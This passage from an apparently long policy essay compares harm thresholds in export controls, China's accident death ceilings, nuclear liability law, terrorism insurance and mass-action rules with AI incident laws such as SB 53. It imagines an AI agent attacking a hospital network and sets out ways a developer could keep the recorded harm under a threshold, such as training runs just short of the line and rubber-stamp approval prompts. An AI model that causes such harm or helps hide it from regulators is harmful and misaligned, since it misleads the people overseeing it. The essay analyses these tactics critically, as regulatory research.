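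The density test is partly a rule against splitting chips. The trade publication Export Compliance Daily reports that the department wanted to stop companies from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". If a designer cut an A800, with a density of about 6, into two equal chips, each would have a processing performance of 2,496, far below 4,800. But the area would also halve, so the density would still be about 6 and both chips would be restricted. Thirds, at 1,664 each, would be restricted too. Quarters, at 1,248 each, would not be, but a buyer would then have to connect four times as many chips.

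The new rule also created a middle tier, which makes it somewhat more graduated. According to the market research firm TrendForce, this tier includes chips with a processing performance from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) explains that exporters of these "gray zone" chips must notify the department, which replies within 25 days.

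Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. The table compares it with the earlier chips and the limits.

| | Processing performance | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2022 limits (both needed)** | 4,800 | 600 | None |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 |
| **2023 middle tier, first route** | 2,400 | None | 1.6 |
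| **2023 middle tier, second route** | 1,600 | None | 3.2 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 |

The H20 falls just outside both routes into the middle tier. Its processing performance is 1.3% below the first route's threshold of 2,400, and its density of 2.9 is too low for the second. Nvidia reduced only what the government was measuring, and it restored the transfer rate, which the rule no longer limited, to 900, the same as the H100's. But Nvidia cut processing performance far more for the H20 than for the A800, so the 2023 limits did constrain what it could sell.

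In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license for the H20 as well, even though the chip was below the published limits. Nvidia said in July that the government had promised to grant the licenses. The Fab's *The October 2023 Reload* describes the export controls as a "rolling negotiation", with each workaround leading to a new rule within about a year. Regulators can repeat this process for chips because they can inspect each new product, but a harm threshold might not be tested again for many years.

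### Rules about who uses the chips

The most recent changes concern buyers and users more than chip specifications. On May 31, 2026, the department confirmed that exporters need a license to sell advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries for 18 months, though Trump administration officials disputed that there had been a loophole.

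Chinese companies could also rent computing power from data centers abroad that owned chips the companies weren't allowed to buy. Renting resembles reclassification, since the earlier controls covered a sale but not a rental that gave the customer much the same thing. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes a November 16 rule that closes this route. The rule takes effect after 90 days and applies to overseas data centers that provide "significant computing power" to firms in restricted countries, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). If the rule doesn't define "significant" with a number, companies will find it harder to design a service just below the line, but also harder to know when they need a license.

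### What AI developers can control

Nvidia knew the limits in advance, could set the transfer rate exactly and lost little by reducing it. A developer can't hold casualties to 50 with that precision, but it can control other quantities in the same laws. Most of these laws define a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. A company could plan a training run that stops 1% short of that, with hardly any effect on the model. The companies with the strongest models are probably too far above the line to benefit from this, so any bunching would be among smaller developers.

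SB 53 mostly leaves out cyberattacks that have meaningful human oversight, so a developer could also design its agent to ask the user to approve each action, knowing that most users will click without reading. A court might not consider that oversight meaningful, but the developer could argue that it was, and the agent would be about as dangerous as before.

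## China's ceilings on accidental deaths

Starting in 2004, China's central government set each province an annual ceiling on accidental deaths, and officials who exceeded it risked losing a promotion. The totals they reported fell just under the ceiling far more often than chance could explain. This ceiling resembles a harm threshold counted in casualties more closely than any other cutoff economists have measured.

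### Death ceilings and promotions

In January 2004, the State Council, China's cabinet, ordered national and local governments to set safety targets. The next month, the national safety regulator announced "death ceilings" for each province. One ceiling covered all accidental deaths. Others covered particular industries, such as coal mining and railways, or accidents that killed at least three or at least ten people. Road accidents and fires had their own ceilings, which included victims who were not at work.

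The regulator aimed to cut deaths by 2.5% in the first year, but they fell by only about 0.2%. China Daily (2005) reported 136,755 accidental deaths for 2004, 315 fewer than the year before.

Provinces had to report their accidental deaths every quarter, and the regulator published the figures next to the ceilings in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. In *Staying beneath the death ceiling*, a 2017 interview with the American Economic Association, the economist Raymond Fisman gives the example of a province with a ceiling of 1,300 deaths. Its leaders' careers would not suffer if 1,300 people died, but they probably wouldn't advance any further if 1,301 did. The ceiling was therefore a notch like those in tax schedules, except that it affected officials' careers instead of their tax bills.

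Reported deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012, so the program seemed to work very well. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) examined whether the figures were believable.

### A sharp break at the ceiling

For each province, year and category, the two economists divided reported deaths by the ceiling. A province with 1,287 deaths and a ceiling of 1,300 has a ratio of 0.99. They had enough data for eight categories from 2005 to 2012. For overall deaths, the 248 ratios (31 provinces over eight years) averaged 0.94.

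If nobody had adjusted the figures, ratios of 1.01 should have been nearly as common as ratios of 0.99. Fisman and Wang estimated the distribution separately above and below 1 and compared the two estimates at that point. They found a sharp drop, estimated at −2.72, that would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tries. If that figure is on the logarithmic scale this test normally uses, results just above the ceiling were only about 7% as common as results just below it.

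All the other categories also had a break at one. The break was smallest for fires and for accidents with three or more deaths, which are probably the hardest to hide or relabel.

Fisman and Wang then checked the running totals at the end of September for a break at 75% of the yearly ceiling, which one might expect if provinces had been steering toward their ceilings all year. They found one only in coal mining, where many provinces were already close to the full-year ceiling by then. The break at the full-year ceiling therefore appeared mostly in the last three months.

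Someone was probably adjusting the count as well as the risk, because safety measures are not precise enough to explain a break this sharp. They could contribute to a late break, since a province near its ceiling in October can shut its most dangerous mines until January. But the average province reported about 2,960 deaths a year, or 740 a quarter. Even if officials controlled the risk perfectly and deaths were independent, chance would typically move a quarter's total by about 27, or 1% of the yearly figure. Accidents that kill several people at once would make the total less predictable. Officials could narrow the spread by reacting through December, but some provinces should still have exceeded their ceilings by a handful of deaths.

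Officials also had a reason not to report far fewer deaths than the ceiling allowed. The regulator based each new ceiling largely on the previous year's deaths, so a province that reported 10% fewer deaths could expect a ceiling 5% or 6% lower the next year. A very low figure might also have attracted an audit. Fisman and Wang looked for provinces that had overreported deaths to get a higher ceiling and found no sign of it, though they could check only one category.

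The figures in SB 53 don't change in response to past reports, so a developer that under-reported casualties would have less reason to stop just below 50. It might report 30 instead, which a test for bunching would not detect.

### "No safety, no promotion"

Provincial governments divided their ceilings among municipalities, and some adopted "No safety, no promotion" rules, which made a local official's promotion depend on meeting the local ceiling. Guangdong adopted the first such rule in 2005, and 20 of the 31 provinces had one by June 2015.

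Fifteen provinces adopted the rule during the years Fisman and Wang studied, so the two economists could compare each province before and after adoption. Adoption was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of exceeding a ceiling, which had been 19%. The effect is large, but the evidence is weak because the estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level. They found no clear effect on how high deaths were relative to the ceiling.

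The paper's abstract describes this result as larger declines in accidental deaths, but only *reported* deaths may have declined. A mayor whose promotion depends on the count has a reason to inspect factories, but he and his superiors also both benefit from a low count, which makes it easier for them to agree on a false one. Fisman and Wang acknowledge both possibilities. Among provinces that met their ceilings, the distribution of results was almost the same with and without the rule, so the rule seems to have worked mainly by getting provinces that would have exceeded their ceilings to meet them.

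### Evidence that work became safer

Even the earliest figures look too low. The official workplace death rate for 2005 was 1.8 per 100,000 people, about the same as in the United States, a much richer country. But if officials left out the same share of deaths every year, the downward trend would still be real.

The best evidence of a real improvement comes from coal mining. Yang, Krul and Sims (2022), in *Uncovering coal mining accident coverups*, report that official deaths per million tons of coal fell from 3.85 in 2001 to 0.08 in 2019. If mines had reported every death in 2001 and become no safer since, they would have had to hide 98% of deaths in 2019 to produce that fall. Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, considers it "almost impossible" that the official data show a remarkable improvement that did not happen. In *Work safety*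 (2021), China Labour Bulletin, which campaigns for Chinese workers, also describes China as "undeniably" safer to work in than a decade earlier.

It's unclear how much the ceilings contributed to this improvement. Coal deaths began to fall before 2004, and the government was also closing small mines and tightening licensing. Wright argues that state policy was central to the speed and size of the improvement, but that economic development and changes in the labor market also mattered.

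In *Race to Safety*, Shi and Xi offer more direct evidence that promotions mattered. They studied quarterly deaths in 163 coal-producing cities from 2001 to 2011. A city's coal deaths tended to fall when deaths fell in other cities in the same province, but not when they fell in nearby cities across a provincial border. City leaders compete for promotion mainly within their province, so Shi and Xi conclude that this competition pushed them to improve safety. The connection within provinces became stronger after 2005, when the central government introduced harsher sanctions for safety failures.

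Cities could instead have been competing to under-report deaths. Shi and Xi tested for this in two ways, one of which assumed that officials manipulate the figures more in the fourth quarter. Neither test suggested that under-reporting explained the result. Still, the death figures came from local authorities, and the study concerns competition over safety in general, not the ceilings.

Liu (2023), in *Where Are the Missing Dead?*, is more skeptical about the fall in deaths. Using records of 13,350 fatal accidents from 2000 to 2005, Liu estimates that the ceilings reduced reported deaths by 33.8%, but only in sectors where officials could not monitor each other's reports. The online appendix shows no clear change in road deaths, and a fall of about 42% in the other sectors combined. A real improvement in safety shouldn't depend on whether officials can check each other's figures, so the fall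 looks like misreporting.

Another explanation is that a province can close a mine more easily than it can make its roads safe. Fisman and Wang found a break at the ceiling for road deaths too, so mutual monitoring didn't prevent manipulation of the road figures, at least in later years. Most likely, work did become safer, for several reasons, and officials also adjusted the final count. *Work Safety Regulation in China* (Suttmeier 2023), a review of a book by the political scientist Jie Gao, describes a similar combination of real gains and cheating. The central government dropped the ceilings in 2016 without explaining why.

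### How deaths left the count

The break at the ceiling is not enough to tell how officials removed deaths from the count. Fisman told the AEA that he and Wang were not claiming that deaths went unreported, only that officials found some way to "fudge the numbers". The methods are known from journalism, official notices and exposed cover-ups.

According to a Chinese newspaper report that Fisman and Wang cite, an accident victim's death counted as a road death only if it occurred within seven days of the accident. Later deaths counted as natural. Near the end of the year, officials therefore had a reason to keep badly injured people alive for at least eight days.

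Other deaths were reported under a different cause or category. After an accident at the Baiyun coal mine killed three workers in 2013, the owner offered each family 1.3 million yuan (about $160,000), and the families declared that the men had died of stomach disease. The owner paid 1 million at once and promised the rest in two installments, after one month and five months, if the accident stayed secret. Mines have also described accidents as natural disasters and left subcontracted workers out of their figures. In 2007, the regulator had to issue a note clarifying that deaths at unlicensed firms counted as workplace deaths, but the note had no legal force.

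An explosion at the Jiajiabao mine in 2005 killed 36 workers. The owner moved 17 of the bodies to neighboring Inner Mongolia with the approval of county officials, and the reported toll was 19.

Yang and colleagues collected 180 cases of coal mining accidents that were covered up and later exposed. Only 27% became public within two days, and 5% took more than a year. One mine hid 24 deaths for over three years.

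Most of these methods have an equivalent in counting the victims of an AI incident. The table uses the earlier example of an AI agent that attacks a hospital network.

| Method in China | Step in the AI count | How it might work |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a victim alive past the seventh day | Setting the date when counting stops | The developer closes its tally after 30 days, before several patients die |
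| Declaring a death natural | Deciding what caused each death | The developer attributes a death to the patient's existing illness |
| Leaving out unlicensed firms or subcontractors | Deciding whose deaths count | The developer excludes patients at clinics that used an unauthorized copy of the model |
| Moving bodies to another region | Assigning each death to an incident | The developer treats each hospital as a separate incident |
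| Delaying the report | Deciding when the developer "discovered" the incident | The developer waits for a full investigation before confirming any deaths |
| Paying families for silence | Finding the victims | The developer settles claims early and requires confidentiality |

Not all of these would be dishonest. A patient who was already dying may well have died of the illness, and a developer needs time to investigate. They are therefore more likely than outright lies. An employee can resolve five doubtful cases in the company's favor without inventing anything, and near a threshold, five cases could be enough to keep the company under it.

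### Accident grades

The death ceilings applied to yearly totals, whereas SB 53 applies to a single incident. China's accident grades are a closer equivalent to SB 53. The State Council's *Regulations on the Reporting, Investigation and Handling of Work Safety Accidents* (2007) define the grades by deaths, serious injuries or direct economic loss, and reaching any one of the three figures is enough to place an accident in a grade. Yang and colleagues list which level of government investigates each grade.

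| Grade | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct loss in yuan | Investigated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Under 3 | Under 10 | Under 10 million | County |
| Relatively significant | 3 to 9 | 10 to 49 | 10 to 50 million | Prefecture |
| Significant | 10 to 29 | 50 to 99 | 50 to 100 million | Province |
| Particularly significant | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million or more | State Council |

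A mine owner with 30 deaths instead of 29 therefore faces investigators from the central government, who are less likely to be friends of the local officials. The highest grade also brings larger fines. The loss figures are far below $1 billion, since 100 million yuan was worth about $13 million in 2007. Counting only *direct* losses also creates an obvious opportunity to reclassify losses as indirect.

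There is good evidence that people have falsified death tolls to get accidents into a lower grade. In 27 of the 180 exposed cover-ups, the mine reported the accident but understated the deaths. The false figure lowered the accident by one grade in 25 of these cases and by two grades in the other two. Two of the false figures were the highest possible within the lower grade. An explosion at the state-owned Babao mine in 2013 killed 36 people, but the first report gave 29. A gas explosion in Hunan in 2017 killed 10, but the report gave nine.

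These are only the cover-ups that failed, so they can't show how common the practice was. If mines and other employers had often reported three deaths as two, recorded accidents with two deaths should have become more common after 2004, when provinces first had a ceiling for accidents with three or more. Liu's appendix, which uses a wider set of records, shows no such increase. If anything, accidents with two deaths and accidents with three both seem to have become less common. But Liu's data end in 2005, before the State Council issued the 2007 regulations, and an accident that an employer hid completely would not appear in either count.

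Complete concealment was much more common than understatement, accounting for 153 of the 180 exposed cases. The hidden accidents killed 4.5 people on average, compared with 13.3 in the accidents with understated tolls, probably because a large accident is harder to hide. Chinese law requires employers to report workplace accidents of any grade within an hour, so a low reporting threshold doesn't prevent concealment by itself. If California required developers to report every AI-related injury, they could no longer claim that an incident was too small to report, but some might still keep quiet to avoid an investigation.

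Local officials took part in 7% of the cover-ups of accidents in the lowest grade and in four of the five cover-ups in the highest. Superiors hold these officials responsible for serious accidents, so the people who should have checked a mine's reported death toll often wanted it to be low too. The punishments were also fairly mild. In 80 cases with an official investigation report, the authorities fined the company 84% of the time but closed the mine or suspended production only 11% of the time.

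### Blue-sky days

Chinese air pollution figures have a similar break. The government judged cities partly on their number of "blue sky" days, when an air pollution index was 100 or lower. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2012), in *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, found suspiciously few readings just above 100 compared with those just below. But the official index rose and fell with satellite measurements of particles in the air, so most of its information was probably real.

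Changing a reading from 102 to 99 barely affects a city's average pollution, but it adds a whole blue-sky day. The index could therefore still give some indication of whether the air was getting cleaner, while the number of blue-sky days would be misleading. Similarly, if developers shaded their figures only near a threshold, a register of estimated casualties would still be useful, but one that published only the number of incidents above the threshold could be badly wrong.

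The satellites also provided a measurement that city officials didn't control. Hospital records and insurance payments could do the same for AI incidents only if someone linked them to the model involved.

### How far the comparison goes

Chinese officials themselves reported the deaths by which their superiors judged them. Developers would be in much the same position under SB 53, which relies largely on their own reports. But Suttmeier notes that China lacks an investigative free press, independent labor organizations and strong accident insurance, all of which help expose unsafe employers elsewhere. In the United States, families can also hire lawyers who profit from finding more victims. Concealing an entire accident that killed dozens of people would therefore be much harder in California than in a Chinese mining county. The cause of a death could still be disputed, because a coroner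 who records that a patient died may not know that an AI system delayed the treatment.

Yearly totals are also easier to manipulate than the toll of one disaster. A province with 3,000 deaths across hundreds of unrelated accidents can lower its total by 1% by reclassifying 30 deaths. After a disaster that kills 51 people, journalists may know all 51 names, so a developer would probably dispute the number of serious injuries instead.

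The death ceilings have more in common with the ARCH Act's twelve-month totals. A developer with 99 deaths counted against it would be in much the same position as a province with 1,300, and it too could find, among many separate cases, the one or two deaths it needed to keep out of the count. But the Chinese count restarted each January, so a death delayed into the new year did not count toward the previous year's ceiling. The ARCH Act uses a rolling period, so the same delay would usually make no difference.

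## The nuclear accident threshold in the Price-Anderson Act

Under the Price-Anderson Act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants, decides whether an accident has crossed a harm threshold and become an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Plant operators therefore don't make this decision about their own accidents, whereas officials in China reported the same figures by which their superiors judged them. If the Commission declares an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, victims no longer need to prove that the operator was careless. It has never declared one, even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

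### What a declaration changes

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to help start a commercial nuclear industry. The act limited operators' liability for an accident and ensured that insurance would be available to pay claims. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 89-645* (1966) added the category of "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", an event that releases radioactive material or radiation offsite in amounts the Atomic Energy Commission considers "substantial", and that has caused or will probably cause substantial offsite damage.

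After a declaration, operators and their insurers lose several defenses that they agreed in advance to waive in their insurance and indemnity contracts. They can't argue that they took reasonable care or that the victim was partly at fault. They also can't argue that a claim is too late if the victim sues within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. The 1966 law cut off all such claims ten years after the accident, which could exclude cancers, since they can take decades to appear. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, has no such cutoff.

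Victims must still prove that they were harmed, that the accident caused the harm and how much they lost. A declaration therefore makes liability close to strict but doesn't guarantee anyone a payment. Suppose a farmer can show that an accident cost her $400,000 but has only a 30% chance of proving negligence. Her expected recovery is $120,000 without a declaration and $400,000 with one. The ARCH Act would make a similar change once harm reached $1 billion, but courts would decide whether it had. Under Price-Anderson, the Commission's decision is "final and conclusive", and no court can review it.

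### The two-part test

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences* sets out the test in sections 140.84 and 140.85 of Title 10. An accident must meet at least one of the radiation criteria and at least one of the damage criteria. (The rem is a unit of radiation dose. An average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources.)

| Part of the test | What the Commission considers | Threshold |
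|---|---|---|
| Radiation | Dose that someone offsite received or could have received | More than 20 rem to the whole body or bone marrow, 30 to the thyroid or another organ, or 60 to the skin |
| Radiation | Contaminated property offsite | At least 100 square meters above set levels |
| Damage | Deaths and hospitalizations offsite | Five people within 30 days |
| Damage | Financial loss offsite | $2.5 million for one person, or $5 million in total |
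| Damage | Financial loss spread among many people | $5,000 each for at least 50 people, and $1 million in total |

These rules settle several questions that SB 53 leaves open. An injured person counts only if hospitalized with "objective clinical evidence of physical injury" from the radioactive or otherwise hazardous material. Financial loss includes the cost of making property usable again, the loss of its use, its value if restoration isn't practical, and the cost of protective measures such as evacuation. The Commission can use estimates instead of waiting for courts to decide each claim. The rules also allow aggregation under the radiation criteria, where an event can consist of "one or more related happenings".

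The rules still contain arbitrary lines. A fifth victim who enters the hospital on day 31 doesn't count, much as Chinese accident victims who died after the seventh day weren't counted. If the operator owns or leases land next to the plant, contamination there must be ten times as intense to qualify.

The dollar figures date from 1968, and nobody has adjusted them for inflation. Five million dollars then would be worth more than $45 million now, so the financial criteria have become much easier to meet. Inflation has not eased the radiation criteria, which an accident must also meet.

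The Commission set the test's radiation levels so low that it considered substantial damage "extremely unlikely" unless an accident had exceeded them, an assumption that Three Mile Island proved wrong. It did not intend the levels to mark the point at which people get hurt.

### The Commission's decision on Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident badly damaged the reactor but released relatively little radiation outside the plant. The governor advised pregnant women and families with young children who lived nearby to leave.

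In its decision, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980) reported that the highest dose any real person received was probably about 0.075 rem, less than 1/250 of the whole-body threshold. But the test also covers doses people could have received, so the Commission's staff calculated the dose for a hypothetical person who always moved to wherever the radiation was strongest. Even this person's doses were generally about a tenth of the thresholds.

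Lawyers for the victims proposed a different hypothetical person, a child who stayed at the edge of the site and always moved downwind during the 43 days of releases. They argued that this child's thyroid dose would reach the threshold. The Commission rejected the scenario as unrealistic. Both sides had the same measurements, so they were mostly arguing about which hypothetical person counted.

The staff also had to decide where "offsite" began and when the accident ended. They counted land that the operator owned outside the plant's permanent fence as offsite. They chose May 9 as the end of the accident because releases had returned to normal levels by then, and the Commission agreed that any later release above the permitted levels would be a separate incident. The victims' lawyers wanted the Commission to wait until no more releases were possible. The Commission had a reasonable argument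 that victims needed a prompt decision, but in effect it separated any future harm from the harm that had already happened.

The Commission also said it would treat the radiation thresholds as a guide, because dose estimates always contain errors. If reasonable calculations gave a dose in the "basic range" of the threshold, such as tens of rem, it would consider the criterion met. This leaves less to gain from a small change in an estimate, since 19 rem might qualify as well as 21. But it also makes close cases harder to predict, and nobody can appeal the decision.

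The Commission made no finding on damage, and didn't need to, because the radiation criteria had not been met. People had claimed for mental suffering, lower property values and lost business, all of which were hard to estimate before trial. It also wasn't clear that Congress had meant to include losses not caused by a substantial release of radiation.

This was probably the right result under the rules as written. The doses were so low that no plausible choice by the staff would have changed the result, so the case is weak evidence that the Commission was protecting the industry. The commissioners had reservations about the rules, and one, Victor Gilinsky, thought the radiation thresholds reflected an outdated and overly relaxed view of acceptable doses.

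However, the Commission did not rule until April 16, 1980, 385 days after the accident. It had asked the public for information in a notice on July 23, 1979, almost four months after the accident. Under its rules, an accident doesn't qualify if the Commission fails to decide within 90 days of such a notice, but the Commission can extend the deadline. In February 1980, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Determination of Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (1980) moved the deadline to March 14, and a later notice moved it to April 18. Until the ruling, people who had already sued did not know whether they would have to prove negligence, which made it hard to judge a settlement offer.

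An agency with the same role in AI incidents could prevent a developer from closing the matter by recording 50 casualties instead of 51. But the agency would need information from the developer. At Three Mile Island, the staff used work by the plant's operator and industry consultants as well as by federal agencies and the state. Outsiders can measure radiation, but the best evidence of what an AI system did may be in the developer's own logs.

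### Claims after the decision

The decision left victims to sue under ordinary state law, but insurers still paid. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers had begun advancing living expenses to evacuated families during the accident. They also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. Insurers paid a total of about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

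A declaration would have helped people who could prove their losses but not the operator's negligence. It would have helped much less with cancer claims, because claimants would still have had to prove that the accident caused their cancer, and the highest likely dose was only 0.075 rem.

*Withdrawal of Proposed Rule and Denial of Petition for Rulemaking* (Travers, 2000) explains that most of the $71 million went toward evacuation costs. Travers, the head of the Commission's staff, thought the financial losses from another such accident would probably satisfy the damage part of the test before the injuries did. Three Mile Island therefore seems to have caused far more than $5 million of damage while its radiation stayed far below the thresholds. A victim of a similar accident could lose a business to an evacuation and still have to prove negligence because the radiation was too weak.

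In July 1979, two groups connected with Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organization, asked the Commission to change the test. In 1985 the Commission proposed three alternatives. Two would have lowered the whole-body threshold from 20 rem to 5. The third would have replaced the two-part test with a list of three conditions, any one of which would be enough.

One of the Commission's reasons for considering a change was that injuries were hard to count, since some physical symptoms of stress resemble those of acute radiation injury. Someone who became ill after a frightening evacuation might therefore be mistaken for a radiation victim. Injuries could be similarly hard to count if an AI-driven attack on a hospital network caused panic as well as delayed treatment.

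By 2000, the staff had decided the existing test was adequate. Travers argued that Congress had wanted to remove defenses only after an exceptional event, and that a 5-rem threshold was too close to the doses nuclear workers could legally receive. Under the third alternative, a sufficiently high radiation reading could have led to a declaration even if nobody had been harmed. One member of the public had warned that a lower threshold would raise insurance premiums and might eventually make insurance unavailable.

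The Commission rejected the petition that year. Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000) complained about how long the answer had taken. Travers had already said, in effect, that the Commission had dealt promptly with the request about Three Mile Island itself and had given the rest a low priority. A threshold of 5 rem probably wouldn't have changed the 1980 result.

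### Three layers of payment

The Price-Anderson Act also determines who pays, whether or not the Commission makes a declaration. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each large plant must have $500 million of liability insurance for its site. If damage to the public exceeds that amount, the operators of all 95 participating reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $165.9 million if a 5% surcharge is added.

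Together, these two layers provide about $16.3 billion for one accident. Under the act, the industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide more. The table applies the current amounts to three accidents.

| Damage to the public | Site insurance | All reactor operators | Left to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | $0 | $0 |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $4.5 billion, or $47.4 million per reactor | $0 |
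| $50 billion | $500 million | $15.8 billion, or $165.9 million per reactor | $33.7 billion |

Victims might not receive the money quickly. Operators pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the $4.5 billion in the second example would take about two years. If there is too little money to pay valid claims in the meantime, the Commission can ask Congress for an advance or borrow from the Treasury with Congress's approval. Operators then repay the money with interest.

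The final $33.7 billion in the third example is much less certain. The law commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it considers necessary for "full and prompt compensation", but it does not specify where the money would come from. The president must propose at least one compensation plan within 90 days of a court finding that damage may exceed the limit. Congress could tax the nuclear industry or use general revenue, or it could fail to agree. In the meantime, a court would have to approve any payments beyond the first 15% of the limit, or about $2.4 billion.

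The change from insurance to shared payments at $500 million is a kink. If damage rises to $501 million, the operators together owe $1 million, or about $10,500 per reactor, so each would gain little by moving the damage estimate just below the line. In the ARCH Act example, by contrast, a small increase in recorded harm raised the developer's expected payment by $713 million.

The disadvantage is that the company responsible for an accident pays for little of the damage to the public. If it owns one reactor, each extra dollar of damage between $500 million and the limit costs it about one cent, and damage beyond the limit costs it nothing. Critics call the limit an unjustified subsidy. Supporters answer that victims get a reliable source of money that ordinary lawsuits might not provide. The operator still has strong reasons to avoid an accident, since it could lose the reactor and would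 have to clean up the site. The Commission requires at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance for that cleanup.

The layers still leave room for disputes over how many incidents occurred. In the 2011 Fukushima disaster, three reactors released radiation and caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar American disaster would have a $47.8 billion liability limit, because operators would contribute separately for each of the three reactors. If it counted as one incident, the limit would be $16.3 billion. Victims would therefore want the disaster counted as three incidents, while operators would want it counted as one. Under SB 53, by contrast, splitting an incident helps the developer.

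The system also has a notch in reactor size, because only reactors that can generate at least 100 megawatts of electricity contribute to the shared layer. NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, has planned plants with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each. A six-reactor plant could generate 462 megawatts but would owe nothing to the shared layer, while a single 100-megawatt reactor could owe $165.9 million after someone else's accident. Nothing in the Congressional Research Service's account suggests that NuScale chose 77 megawatts for this reason. But designers can control a reactor's capacity much more easily than anyone can control the damage from an accident, so this threshold would be the easiest to respond to.

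In 2024, Congress extended the Commission's authority to cover new reactors under the act until the end of 2065. No American accident has caused enough damage to require money from the second layer.

### Terrorism insurance and the Boston Marathon bombing

Federal terrorism insurance also relies on an official to decide which events qualify. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 to have the federal government share their losses. The program covers an attack only if the Treasury secretary certifies it as an act of terrorism, after consulting the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security. The Treasury secretary cannot certify an attack unless it causes more than $5 million in property and casualty insurance losses. As with a nuclear accident, courts cannot review the decision.

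The federal government pays only if insurers' losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in a year. It then covers 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible, which is 20% of that insurer's premiums from the relevant types of insurance in the previous year. The program stops paying once total losses reach $100 billion in a year.

On April 15, 2013, two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 260. President Barack Obama called the bombing an act of terror, but the Treasury never certified it under the federal terrorism insurance program. The losses that counted toward the program's $5 million threshold may have been too small, because the program excludes health insurance, which pays for much of the hospital care after an attack. An attack can injure hundreds of people and still fall below a threshold based on property and casualty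 claims.

Certification might also have hurt some of the businesses near the finish line. Companies that decline terrorism coverage often have policies that exclude certified acts. If the bombing had been certified, a restaurant's insurer could have used such an exclusion to refuse to pay for broken windows and lost business that the restaurant could otherwise have claimed for. The government would not have paid either, because total losses were far below the minimum for federal payments, which was $100 million at the time. Officials therefore had little practical reason to certify the bombing, even if they believed it met the definition.

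In 2013, the statute set no deadline for the decision, so a business could have waited indefinitely to find out whether the exclusion applied. In 2015, Congress told the Treasury to study the certification process and write rules on its timing. A 2019 law extended the program until December 31, 2027.

The Treasury did not certify any attack in the program's first two decades. That record, like the absence of any nuclear declaration, could mean that no event qualified or that officials were reluctant to act. An agency responsible for AI incidents could be similarly reluctant, especially if it had reviewed the developer's safety plan, because a declaration would suggest that it had missed something. Changing the default could help. The nuclear rules treat 90 days without a decision as a no, but an AI law could treat it as a yes, so that the agency would have to explain publicly why an incident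 did not qualify.

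## Lawsuits kept under 100 plaintiffs

Lawyers decide for themselves how many people to name in a lawsuit, whereas an agency decides whether an accident has crossed the Price-Anderson Act's threshold. Under the Class Action Fairness Act of 2005, a defendant can often move a case from state to federal court once 100 or more people want their claims tried together. Lawyers with hundreds of clients have responded by filing several suits with fewer than 100 plaintiffs each, and federal appeals courts have generally allowed this.

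### The hundredth plaintiff

Plaintiffs suing under state law can usually keep a case in state court by suing at least one defendant from their own state. The 2005 act took that option away for large cases. The U.S. Code's *Diversity of citizenship; amount in controversy; costs* (2023) defines a "mass action" as a civil case in which at least 100 people's claims for money "are proposed to be tried jointly" because they raise common questions. The claims must total more than $5 million, and at least one plaintiff must come from a different state or country than a defendant. The federal court then hears only the individual claims worth more than $75,000.

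A case is not a mass action if the defendant asked the court to join the claims, or if a court combined them only for pretrial work. Class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of a larger group, follow a different rule, under which the claims of all class members "shall be aggregated" and compared with the $5 million line.

Adding a hundredth plaintiff doesn't change what the defendant owes anyone, but it may change which judge and jury decide the case. In a report on the act, a Senate committee complained that lawyers kept nationwide cases before state judges known for "readily certifying classes and approving settlements". The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quotes the report in *Freeman v. Blue Ridge Paper Products, Inc* (2008). The complaint reflected the view of the act's supporters and mostly concerned class actions. Mullenix (2013), in *Class Actions Shrugged*, agrees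 that many plaintiffs' lawyers might prefer friendly state courts but thinks federal court could serve them as well or better, because they can choose to have a mass action join similar cases from around the country. So the size of the benefit from staying in state court is uncertain and probably varies from case to case.

### Plantation workers and cruise passengers

The Ninth Circuit's *Tanoh v. Dow Chemical Co.* (2009) concerned 664 people from the Ivory Coast who said that a pesticide used on banana and pineapple plantations had made them sterile. They sued Dow and other companies in Los Angeles in seven separate suits, each with fewer than 100 plaintiffs. Their lawyers at the Metzger Law Group explain on the firm's web page *Tanoh* that the plaintiffs were divided to avoid removal to federal court.

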